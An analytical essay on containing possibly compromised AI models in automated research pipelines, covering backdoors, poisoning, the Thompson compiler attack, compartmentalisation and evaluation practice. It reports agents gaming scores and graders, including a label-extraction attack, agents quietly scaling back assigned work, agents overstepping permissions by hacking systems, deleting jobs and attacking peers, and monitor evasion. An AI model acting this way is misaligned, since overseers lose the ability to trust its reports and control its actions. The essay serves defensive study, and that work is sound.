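The backdoor in that study only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't establish that so few documents could plant a more complicated behavior, or that such a behavior would survive a developer's later safety training. Companies also filter the web differently, so the same pages might reach one model but not another. The number of documents needed may not stay constant for subtler poisoning either, since Feng and colleagues found that mixing clean answers into a phantom transfer dataset weakened its effect.

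### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Programmers have dealt with an inherited compromise before. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and developers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to hide a backdoor in this cycle:

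1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code, so that whenever the compiler translates the login program, it also inserts a secret password.
2. Add another rule, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules.
3. Build the compiler from this source once, and install it.
4. Delete both rules from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code will now find nothing wrong, but every compiler that the installed one builds from it will contain both rules again.

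Reading the source more carefully doesn't help, and neither does rebuilding the compiler with itself. David A. Wheeler's solution, which he called *diverse double-compiling* and set out most fully in a 2009 dissertation, is to bring in a second compiler from somewhere else. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S and the second compiler T:

1. Build S with A. The result should be identical to A, which confirms that A can reproduce itself.
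2. Build S with T. Call the result X. Its bits will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but X should do exactly what S says.
3. Build S with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, then A and X are two translations of the same source code, so they behave identically. Given the same input, S, they must produce the same output, so Y will match A. If A contains Thompson's rules and T does not, X won't contain them either. Y will then be clean and differ from A.

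T can be a bad compiler, or even a compromised one, as long as it has no trap that would reproduce A's when it compiles S. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in matching ways. However, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If S contains a backdoor in plain sight, the method will reproduce it.

### Can a second lineage do the same for a model?

An AI model that writes the training data for its successor plays a role like the compiler's. People describe how the successor should behave, and the current model turns that description into thousands of examples. A laboratory could copy Wheeler's approach by giving the same description to a model from another lineage, training one successor on each set of examples, and comparing the two successors.

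To find out whether model A's examples carry a hidden trait, the laboratory should train a test student from A's own base model, where evidence suggests the trait will show most clearly. An unrelated base is safer for the model it intends to use. A behavior that appeared in the related student but not in the unrelated one would be a reason to suspect a hidden signal in the data.

The analogy weakens at the last step, because Wheeler's comparison relies on a compiler being able to produce exactly the same bits when given the same input twice. Two successors trained on different examples will never match bit for bit, even if neither teacher is compromised. Even repeated runs of the same recipe can differ noticeably. Dubiński and colleagues used the same training method with different random choices for the three students that acquired the French backdoor, and the share of relevant prompts these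 students answered in French ranged from 15% to 39%.

With enough care, a laboratory can make a training run exactly repeatable on the same data. Repeating the run and getting the same weights would show that nobody altered them after training. But the repeated run would also reproduce any compromise in the data, just as rebuilding Thompson's compromised compiler with itself reproduces his rules.

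So the laboratory has to compare behavior, and a difference no longer proves tampering. If it ran 1,000 tests and flagged differences large enough to arise by chance only 1% of the time, it would expect about ten false alarms when comparing two untampered successors. Training several successors on each set of examples would let the laboratory measure normal variation, but it would cost more.

Matching behavior is even weaker evidence. In the chess experiment, the difference between 58% and 11% would be obvious within a few dozen games. But if a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears in one of every million test prompts, ten thousand prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Diverse double-compiling detects a backdoor without requiring testers to know what triggers it, which no comparison of behavior can do.

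A second lineage is closer to Wheeler's T when the task allows only one correct output. For instance, if two models each write code to remove duplicates from a dataset by the same precise rules, the laboratory can compare the resulting files bit by bit.

### What counts as a separate lineage?

Separation is a matter of degree, and the important links are in how developers built the models, not in who sells them.

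| Link between two models | What it can pass on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained base | Preferences, habits and backdoors, even through unrelated data | Strong |
| One learned from the other's token probabilities | Preferences, and backdoors in some tests | Often strong, even between different bases |
| One learned from the other's text, or both from a third model's | Mistakes and preferences visible in the text, and hidden traits to a small extent | Usually weaker |
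| Overlapping public data | Poisoned documents and widespread errors | Depends on the overlap and the filters |

A laboratory can reasonably treat two models as separate lineages if they come from different pretraining runs, neither was trained on the other's outputs, and they had no common teacher model. Overlapping web data would still expose both to the same poisoned pages. By this standard, two models from one company may be less closely related than two from different companies, if the company pretrained them separately and did not train either on the other's outputs.

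Buyers often cannot check these conditions because few developers publish enough about their training data, but tests can provide some evidence. A very high rate of identical wrong answers, like the one Kim and colleagues found between models from Google and Writer, suggests an undisclosed link. A low rate doesn't rule out a shared backdoor that nobody has triggered. A laboratory that can fine-tune both models can also test whether traits pass between them through generated data. The test should use as much data as the real project would and run in both directions, because Tang and colleagues found that some models transmit traits well but acquire them poorly.

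Even good documentation can be wrong. Tang and colleagues planned to use published Pythia models that were supposed to have started from different random weights. They discovered that the models had all started from the same weights, so they had to train their own.

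## How should a research pipeline be divided to limit what one model touches?

A laboratory with three models of separate lineages still has to decide which model does which tasks. How much of the research a compromised model can affect depends on that decision and on how later work builds on earlier results.

It helps to draw the work as a graph in which each point is something the laboratory has produced, such as a proposal, a script, the raw output of a run, an analysis or a reviewer's verdict. An arrow leads from one item to another if the first was used to make the second. Within a project, the arrows usually follow five stages: a person or model proposes an experiment, implements it in code, runs it, analyzes the output and reviews the conclusion. Between projects, they lead from a finished result to any later work that relies on it. To find a model's reach, the laboratory marks every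 result the model helped produce or evaluate, then follows the arrows forward and marks everything they lead to.

A result is *tainted* if a compromised model could have affected it. It may still be correct, but the laboratory can't rely on it without checking further.

### Sixty projects and three models

Suppose a laboratory divides 60 projects among models A, B and C, and no project builds on another. It could do this in three ways:

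- **Whole projects.** Each model takes 20 projects and carries out every stage, including the review.
- **Rotation.** A does 20 projects that B reviews, B does 20 that C reviews, and C does 20 that A reviews.
- **Fixed stages.** A proposes and implements every project, B runs and analyzes it, and C reviews it.

If A is compromised, it touches 20 projects under the first arrangement, 40 under the second and 60 under the third. Assigning whole projects to one model therefore exposes the fewest projects, but A then judges all its own work, and the laboratory has no independent evidence about any of it.

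Suppose that a compromised model spoils everything it produces and approves everything it reviews. Suppose also that uncompromised models produce faulty work in 5% of projects, and that an uncompromised reviewer catches 80% of faults, whichever model caused them.

| Arrangement | Projects the compromised model touches | Projects in which it reviews its own work | Faulty results accepted among those it touches |
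|---|---|---|---|
| Whole projects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rotation | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Fixed stages, A or B compromised | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Fixed stages, C compromised | 60 | 0 | 3 |

Under rotation, B misses four of the 20 projects A spoiled, and A approves the one faulty project it receives from C. Rotation doubles A's reach but cuts the number of faulty results by three quarters. Better checking often widens reach because each added reviewer is another model that touches the project, so a laboratory that tried only to minimize reach would not let its models check one another.

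If each model is equally likely to be the compromised one, fixed stages lead to an average of nine faulty results, compared with five for rotation. Fixed stages do well if the compromised model is the reviewer, but the laboratory doesn't know in advance which model is compromised.

Counting projects also treats all contact as equally serious. If the laboratory stops trusting A under rotation, it has to redo or closely examine the 20 projects that A carried out, though it can start from B's verdicts. The 20 that A only reviewed need a new review, but most of that work is probably sound. Under fixed stages, the laboratory would have to rerun all 60 projects with new code.

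With six models, the laboratory could form three pairs and give each pair 20 projects. Each model would do ten and review its partner's ten, so a compromised model would touch only 20 projects and never review its own work. But few laboratories have six capable models of separate lineages, and two models that repeatedly review each other have more opportunity to collude than models whose partners change.

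If all 60 projects share a scoring script that A wrote, A can affect all of them under any of these arrangements. Shared tools and datasets therefore need stricter checks than any single project, and a laboratory with little time for review should start with the items that the most others depend on.

### How taint accumulates

Research projects do build on one another. Suppose a third of earlier results are tainted and a new project relies on three of them, chosen independently. The new result is untainted only if all three are, so the probability that it is tainted is:

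1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

The next table shows this probability for other cases. The last column corresponds to rotation, where A touches two thirds of the projects.

| Earlier results used | 5% of them tainted | One third tainted | Two thirds tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 70% | 96% |
| 5 | 23% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If a third of the original results are tainted and a second round of projects builds on the first in the same way, about 97% of the second round will be tainted, even if the compromised model does no further work.

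Choosing inputs independently is close to the worst case. If each model's projects built only on that model's earlier projects, the tainted share would stay at a third, but nobody could combine findings from different models, which is much of the reason for using several. A more practical rule is to let a result move from one stream to another only if it passes a check. Suppose all 20 of A's results are faulty, and the check catches 16 of them and passes the other 40 results. Of the 44 that get through, four are tainted, or one in 11. The probability that a project using three of them is tainted falls from 70% to 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25%.

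Some work needs few such connections. In its account of experiments with teams of AI agents, Anthropic says that when agents search a body of code for security flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't directly undermine the others' work. Coordination is much harder in a large software project, where the parts depend on one another in ways that change as the project grows. Work like the security search is a better place to use a model that the laboratory doesn't fully trust.

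### What does splitting the work buy?

The laboratory has to choose an arrangement before it knows which model, if any, is compromised. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and the projects are again unconnected. The laboratory can assign all 60 projects to one model or 20 whole projects to each of three models.

| Tainted projects | Probability with one model | Probability with three models |
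|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72.9% |
| 20 | – | 24.3% |
| 40 | – | 2.7% |
| 60 | 10% | 0.1% |

Splitting the work doesn't change the expected number of tainted projects, which is six, or 10% of the total. It lowers the chance of losing every project from 10% to 0.1% but raises the chance of losing at least one from 10% to 27%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how the harm grows with the amount lost. A laboratory that loses 20 projects still has 40 sound ones and two models that can help it recover. Splitting is worthwhile if losing all 60 would be more than three times as bad as losing 20. For some dangers, though, such as a leaked secret, the first failure does most of the harm, so splitting suits research results better than access to passwords or model weights.

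The 0.1% figure holds only if the compromises are independent. Suppose each model still has a 10% chance of being compromised, but there is a 5% chance that something they share, such as poisoned web pages, compromises all three at once. The chance of losing everything is then about 5%, fifty times the figure in the table. Dependencies between projects also reduce the benefit of dividing them among models. A result that relies on one project from each model is tainted if any of the three is compromised, so its risk is 27%, compared with 10% if one model had done everything.

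### What should be allowed to leave a compartment?

A boundary limits taint only if what crosses it is narrow enough to check. For this reason, Drexler recommends in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that only a few carefully chosen components communicate directly. A table with fixed columns is easier to check than a free-text report, which can carry persuasion or instructions to the next model along with the findings.

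A series of experiments with automated researchers shows how such boundaries hold up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's answers serve to train a stronger one. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

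Each of the nine copies had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. All of them could read a shared forum and upload code to a common store, and a remote server scored their ideas. Two human researchers had reached a score of 0.23 in seven days. After another five days, the agents reached 0.97.

Scoring on a separate server keeps an agent from rewriting the scoring code, but some agents still got scores that didn't measure what they were meant to. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task that required predicting whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests to get the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with, and that people have to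 inspect the researchers' methods as well as their results.

A score alone can reveal more than the laboratory intended. In a follow-up study, Anthropic reports that Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server and by selecting favorable results. The study doesn't explain how Claude obtained the labels, but a simple attack is possible if a server reports the exact accuracy of, say, 1,000 yes-or-no answers. An agent submits one set, then changes a single answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each answer, the agent can learn every label in 1,001 submissions. The laboratory can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores.

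A better defense is a final test that the agents have never been able to query. In the first study, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on math problems they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was not statistically significant. A laboratory that relied on the 0.97 alone would have made a much stronger claim than the evidence supported.

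The follow-up study added more barriers. Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, such as deception and flattery, and Anthropic withheld some of the tests until the end. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. It enforced a ban on training the other model to copy Claude's alignment, which would have made that model a descendant of Claude. Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehavior still tend to appear in its written reasoning. That argument suggests that Opus 4.8 did at least some of the research as well as the transcript search, so the researcher and the reviewer may share blind spots.

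In both studies, the sandboxes separated agents, not models. If Opus 4.6 had been compromised, all nine agents in the first study would have been too. The agents also tended to produce similar ideas. When Anthropic didn't give them separate starting points, they quickly converged and made much less progress. In the follow-up, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for reducing flattery used the same published technique.

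The first study also gives some evidence against dividing each project into fixed stages. Claude made much less progress when Anthropic required it to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write code. Without that sequence, it ran small trials before committing to large ones. This is one experiment on a problem with an unusually clear score, but it favors treating a whole project as one compartment, letting the agent work freely within it, and having another model check the output.

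An output can also be narrow by being small. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct a version of the stronger Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Its best solution was a set of just over 2,000 training examples built from simple templates or public datasets. Training on this set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A person could read 2,000 examples in a few days. Reading them would not rule out hidden signals like those found in subliminal learning, but templates leave less room for such signals than text a model writes freely.

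### The notebook nobody opened

Agents can also influence one another through their working notes. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an example among the company's own safety process failures. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that appeared harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), they shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring system. Researchers mostly followed the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

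One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimizing data to get around safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research but decided to stop looking for new techniques and refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal, and it took three days for someone to notice the slow progress and read the notebook.

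The agents were all versions of Claude, so some of them might have made the same decision alone. Still, the notebook made one agent's reservation look like an established policy. Nobody had planned for that connection between the agents. The scoring system checked each agent's datasets, but nothing checked its decisions about what the task should be before they reached the others.

The notebook also let the researchers find out. If they had abolished it, each agent might have reduced its effort without leaving a record that people would read. It would be better if agents could share methods and measured results with one another, but put their reasoning and any decision to change the task in a log that people and monitors read and other agents don't. The agents would lose some useful cooperation, since a warning about a bad approach would reach the others only after someone had approved it.

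The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the episode shows misalignment. Inventing ways to make models misaligned is dangerous work, and thezvi asks whether Anthropic should want Claude to go along with it. thezvi faults the process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, because an agent that won't do a task needs to be free to refuse openly. This view is compatible with treating the spread as a warning. A defined output could include a field where the agent must state whether it has declined or changed any part of the task, and any entry would go straight to a person. An honest objector would use the field, but a hostile model would not, so someone would still have to read a sample of the logs.

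### Permissions draw their own arrows

A laboratory can keep its models' notes separate and still leave other channels open between them. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had turned off its monitoring. The agents broke into an internal system for distributing software packages and used filenames there as a message board to share methods of attack. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs that were supposed to be independent.

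It is unclear how strongly such contact changes an agent's behavior. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), cited by Anderson, found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now, though Anderson suggests this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. Agents can also go wrong together without exchanging messages if something in a shared environment affects them all. In a laboratory, the obvious example is the main code repository, which nearly every agent reads.

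Permissions matter as much as communication. In another case from Anthropic's report, described by thezvi, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and old instructions let those agents skip permission checks. Anthropic discovered the problem because the agent deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents with slightly different goals shared a codebase. Some tried to shut the others down and eventually attacked them with self-replicating malware.

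In the graph, permission to overwrite a file is effectively an arrow from the model to that file. Suppose B wrote the scoring script but A had permission to edit it. If the laboratory later stops trusting A, it has to establish that A didn't change the script, which is easy with a complete and reliable history of changes. Without one, it has to treat the script and everything downstream as tainted. A model's possible reach therefore depends on what it had access to, which may be far more than the work it was assigned.

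Each compartment should have its own credentials, with permission to read only the inputs it needs and write only to its own output. An agent that starts other agents should be able to give them no more access than it has, and preferably less.

Tight compartments can hide a harmful plan, because it may look innocent when divided into small enough pieces. In 2025, a hacking group evaded Anthropic's monitoring by using Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and giving them to other copies of Claude. At least one monitor therefore has to see across the compartments, even though the working models don't. Anderson argues that such monitors should always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from another family. Because the monitor sees more than any other model in the laboratory, it should be able to read everything and raise an alarm, but do nothing else.

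### Keeping raw data apart from interpretation

When one model both runs an experiment and analyzes it, the laboratory may receive only the model's account of what happened and have nothing to check it against. It is safer for ordinary software to save the raw output in a store that no model can change, before any model interprets it. The analysis is then a separate item on the graph, and a second model can redo it from the same data. With the flawed honesty script, for example, the laboratory could rescore the saved answers without repeating the experiment.

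This works only if the raw data are unfiltered. A model that chooses which runs to save can bias every later analysis, no matter how many models carry it out. The software should record every run when it starts, including those that later fail or produce disappointing results. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests a similar precaution, in which an independent service issues a record of each task before it begins and later checks the outputs against these records to see whether anything is missing.

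The record also has to remain available when other safeguards are off. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to block conversations about biological weapons did not run on a system that Anthropic used to collect feedback from about 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal testing had disabled both the blocking and the labels that would have marked suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic could still examine many of the 133 million conversations afterwards, and it found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. A laboratory can test for such silent failures by regularly sending known bad inputs to its filters and checking that the filters raise an alarm.

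A reviewer should judge the data and code before reading the author's explanation, since a fluent explanation can make weak work look sound. The laboratory can test whether the explanation influences the reviewer by presenting the same result with different explanations and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Work that needs no trust in its author

A machine-checked proof is the strongest boundary available. The author writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker, such as Lean, verifies each step. The checker's core can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and other people can write a separate checker to confirm its result.

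If the laboratory later loses trust in the model that wrote a proof, it can keep the theorem and everything that follows from it, because a correct checker would have rejected the proof if any step were false.

The checker can't determine whether the author proved the right statement. Suppose a laboratory wants proof that a program correctly removes duplicates from a dataset, and a model proves that no two rows of the output are identical. A program that deletes the whole dataset satisfies this statement too. The laboratory could also require every distinct input row to appear in the output. That rules out an empty output, but two copies of a sentence that differ by one space would still count as distinct.

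A compromised model would therefore concentrate on the statement to be proved and its definitions. It might define "identical" conveniently, or include contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. To prevent this, a person should write or approve the statement before the model starts on the proof, and the model should not be able to change it. The checker should run outside the model's sandbox and report every unproved assumption the proof relies on. Someone also has to check that the laboratory runs the program the proof describes.

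Most research doesn't end in a theorem, but other kinds of output can also be checked to some extent without trusting the author.

| Output | Check that doesn't rely on the author | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the statement is the right one |
| File produced by exact rules | A second model writes its own code, and software compares the files | Whether the rules are right |
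| Experimental result | A repeat run, a new analysis of the raw data, and tests the author never saw | Whether the experiment measures what people think it does |
| Explanation or research plan | None as strong, only the judgment of people and other models | Almost everything |

A laboratory could use this order to assign work. If it has some reason to doubt a capable model, it could have the model search for proofs or write code to exact rules, where a bad answer is likely to fail the check. The model should have much less say over what to prove, which rules to use and which experiments to run, because an error in those choices can pass every later check.

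## Where do AI developers rely on a single model family today?

A research step has *single-source dependence* if nobody can carry it out or check it without a particular model or model family. Dividing projects among several models doesn't remove this dependence if the same family still tests all of them. Anthropic has described several such steps in its *system cards*, the reports developers publish with new models on what they tested and found.

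### A model that helped repair its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, that its staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it. They also used it to help analyze the results.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure its abilities. It added that, as schedules tighten, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't consider the risk significant in this case because it thought its current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

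The second reason is partly circular, because some of that evidence came from in-house tests that Opus 4.6 may have helped to repair. Other evidence didn't depend on those tools. The UK AI Security Institute and two outside companies, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, ran their own tests, and Anthropic observed the model in pilot use. To decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions, because the model had roughly reached the thresholds in the automated tests. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could.

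Neither reason covers honest mistakes. If the model wrongly attributed a failed run to a broken tool and the team dropped the run, the published score would change even though the model had no hidden goal. A laboratory can catch many such errors by running the repaired tools on an older model whose scores it already knows. This check would not stop a hostile model from making a change that affects only its own results.

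### Claude judging Claude

Claude models did much more of the testing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. The main alignment test was an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions. In each session, an *investigator* model invented a situation, played the people in it and tested how Opus 4.8 behaved. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and a *helpful-only* version of Opus 4.7, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Each worked through about 1,300 scenarios, and the same two models did the scoring.

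| Step in testing Opus 4.8 | Claude model that did it | Check from outside the family |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag odd behavior | Opus 4.7 | Researchers read some summaries and transcripts |
| Run the audit sessions | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 was one of two investigators in a smaller audit |
| Score the audit sessions | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were two of three judges in the smaller audit |
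| Score about 1,000 conversations against Claude's *constitution*, which sets out its intended values | Opus 4.7 | No other judge named |
| Review the draft of the alignment assessment | Mythos Preview | Researchers considered its comments |

The last step shows how easily one review can influence another. Mythos Preview could read many of Anthropic's internal discussions. When it was not instructed to avoid such material, it found Claude's review of the previous model's assessment and wrote a very similar one. The published review, written with that instruction, criticized the lack of a test specifically measuring whether Opus 4.8 gamed its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

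According to a published critique of the card, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same training pipeline and tend to reason alike, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions more than the quality of the tests. Anthropic concedes that a model may score well simply because it reasons like its grader, but it cites a test for self-preference and doesn't think this had much effect. According to the critique, that test checks only for favoritism toward work labeled as Claude's. The experiments on self-preference suggest that a judge without this favoritism can still miss errors it would have made itself.

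Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them would never have reversed a significant comparison between models. The results therefore don't depend on the quirks of one investigator, but comparing the two can't reveal problems that both miss.

The smaller audit is better evidence on that point. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute ran it with Petri, an open-source tool. Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures. Two of the three judges came from rival developers, so favoritism among Claude models probably doesn't explain the whole result. However, the published scores are averages across the three judges. Separate scores would show whether the Claude judge was more lenient than the others.

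### What people and monitors caught

Judges from one family might also cover for each other on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview calls this unlikely, mainly because company researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and the automated audit, and found few important failures that the models had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering. The researchers chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't use the models' scores.

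Reading a random sample of sessions is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. If the judges covered up one session in 1,000, someone who read 200 random sessions would have only an 18% chance of seeing an example. Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but it relied largely on Opus 4.6 to grade the results and thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

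A different kind of evidence can help even when the model family stays the same. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to start putting flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behavior, but Anthropic's monitoring system, which used Opus 4.6, detected it. The audit had caught the misaligned models in three earlier exercises.

Even a judge from another family is of little use if it is shown too little of the work. The Opus 4.8 card describes a case in which a model grader read the last 400 kilobytes of a coding session and sent Opus 4.8 back to work if they contained failing tests. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader was wrong. It stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the grader read.

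### Why use a sibling?

One reason to use a model's sibling as the investigator is that a weaker model may not be able to draw out a strong model's worst behavior. Anthropic hopes to make its investigators more capable as the models under test improve, and it expected the helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 to be especially good at eliciting misuse. A developer can build a helpful-only version of its own model but usually can't get one from a competitor.

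Access to a developer's internal material also makes an audit more informative, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Petri's investigators had to simulate everything, while some audit sessions used copies of Anthropic's internal code and began with real sessions from its staff's work. Opus 4.8 easily recognized wholly invented sessions as less realistic than genuine ones, but it had more trouble with those that continued real work.

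That material is also confidential, and sending it to a rival's model could reveal code and training methods. Outside testing also brings security risks. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a misconfigured third-party test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

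These are good reasons to let a sibling run an audit, but weaker reasons to let only siblings judge the results. A judge can work from the finished transcript without access to the internal systems. The developer could remove sensitive details before sending the transcript to an outside model, or run a downloaded model from another lineage on its own computers. Even a less capable judge might be worth using on a sample of sessions, since people could investigate where it disagrees with the main judge.

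### Has the practice changed?

Anthropic still relied on the automated audit in later cards. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier Opus model on overall misaligned behavior, so the method can produce unflattering results. Anthropic also had Claude review the alignment assessment again in a card published after Opus 4.8's.

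Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The parts of the card he covers again include an automated behavioral audit, a METR report on the model's capabilities, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic procedure in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each audit transcript and a judge model scores it. The judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this changed the models' behavior. A judge from another family might score the transcripts differently, but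 it couldn't show how the model would have acted if it had not suspected a test.

All this evidence concerns Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may divide the work differently.

### What can outsiders check?

Outside evidence matters more as automated tests lose their value. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

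Government institutes can design tests that the developer doesn't control. The UK AI Security Institute received a version of Opus 4.8 before release and could choose what to test. It ran the model as a research agent inside a simulated AI company and saw no spontaneous attempts to compromise safety research. In sessions where such an attempt had already begun, Opus 4.8 actively continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. The institute urged caution about these results, partly because Opus 4.8 could tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. It had also tested an early version, not the one Anthropic released. Andon Labs had Opus 4.8 run a simulated retail business and found no clear cases of the misconduct it had seen in other recent models.

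METR has had access to more of Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic reports that METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and had a staff member spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors Claude's work inside the company. That system used Opus 4.6 to flag suspicious actions and summarize them for researchers. It caught nearly all the attacks that a model devised, but almost none that used the human tester's best strategy. The tester also found several new weaknesses. Anthropic patched some and judged them all less severe than the ones it already knew about.

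METR also tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the results were consistent with the model remaining well below Anthropic's engineers in AI research. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

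Competitors can test each other's models too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models for the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. This brought in testers with different methods and no reason to favor the other company's model. But the models were already in public use, so these tests couldn't replace a check before release.

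The Petri audit of Opus 4.8 resembles a successor to that exchange. Neutral organizations ran it, and models from three developers served as judges. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud or mislabeled material while acting as agents. Those findings are a reason to test a model in the job it will do, including judging.

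| Outside check | Access | What still depended on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute on Opus 4.8 | A version from before release | The early version that Anthropic supplied |
| Petri audit of Opus 4.8 | The model, with public scenarios and simulated tools | Opus 4.7 as one of two investigators and one of three judges |
| METR on internal monitoring | Three weeks of attacks on the system | Opus 4.6 as the monitor |
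| METR on research speed | Internal data | Anthropic's data, and its decisions about what to redact |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | The rival's choice of which safeguards to relax |

### Nineteen days without a model

A laboratory can also lose a model that it still trusts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two new models on June 9. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both, and that they returned on July 1.

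Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a customer who used Fable 5 for most work and kept Mythos 5 as a backup would have lost both at once. Fable 5 already passed some sensitive questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which made Opus 4.8 a natural substitute for other work too.

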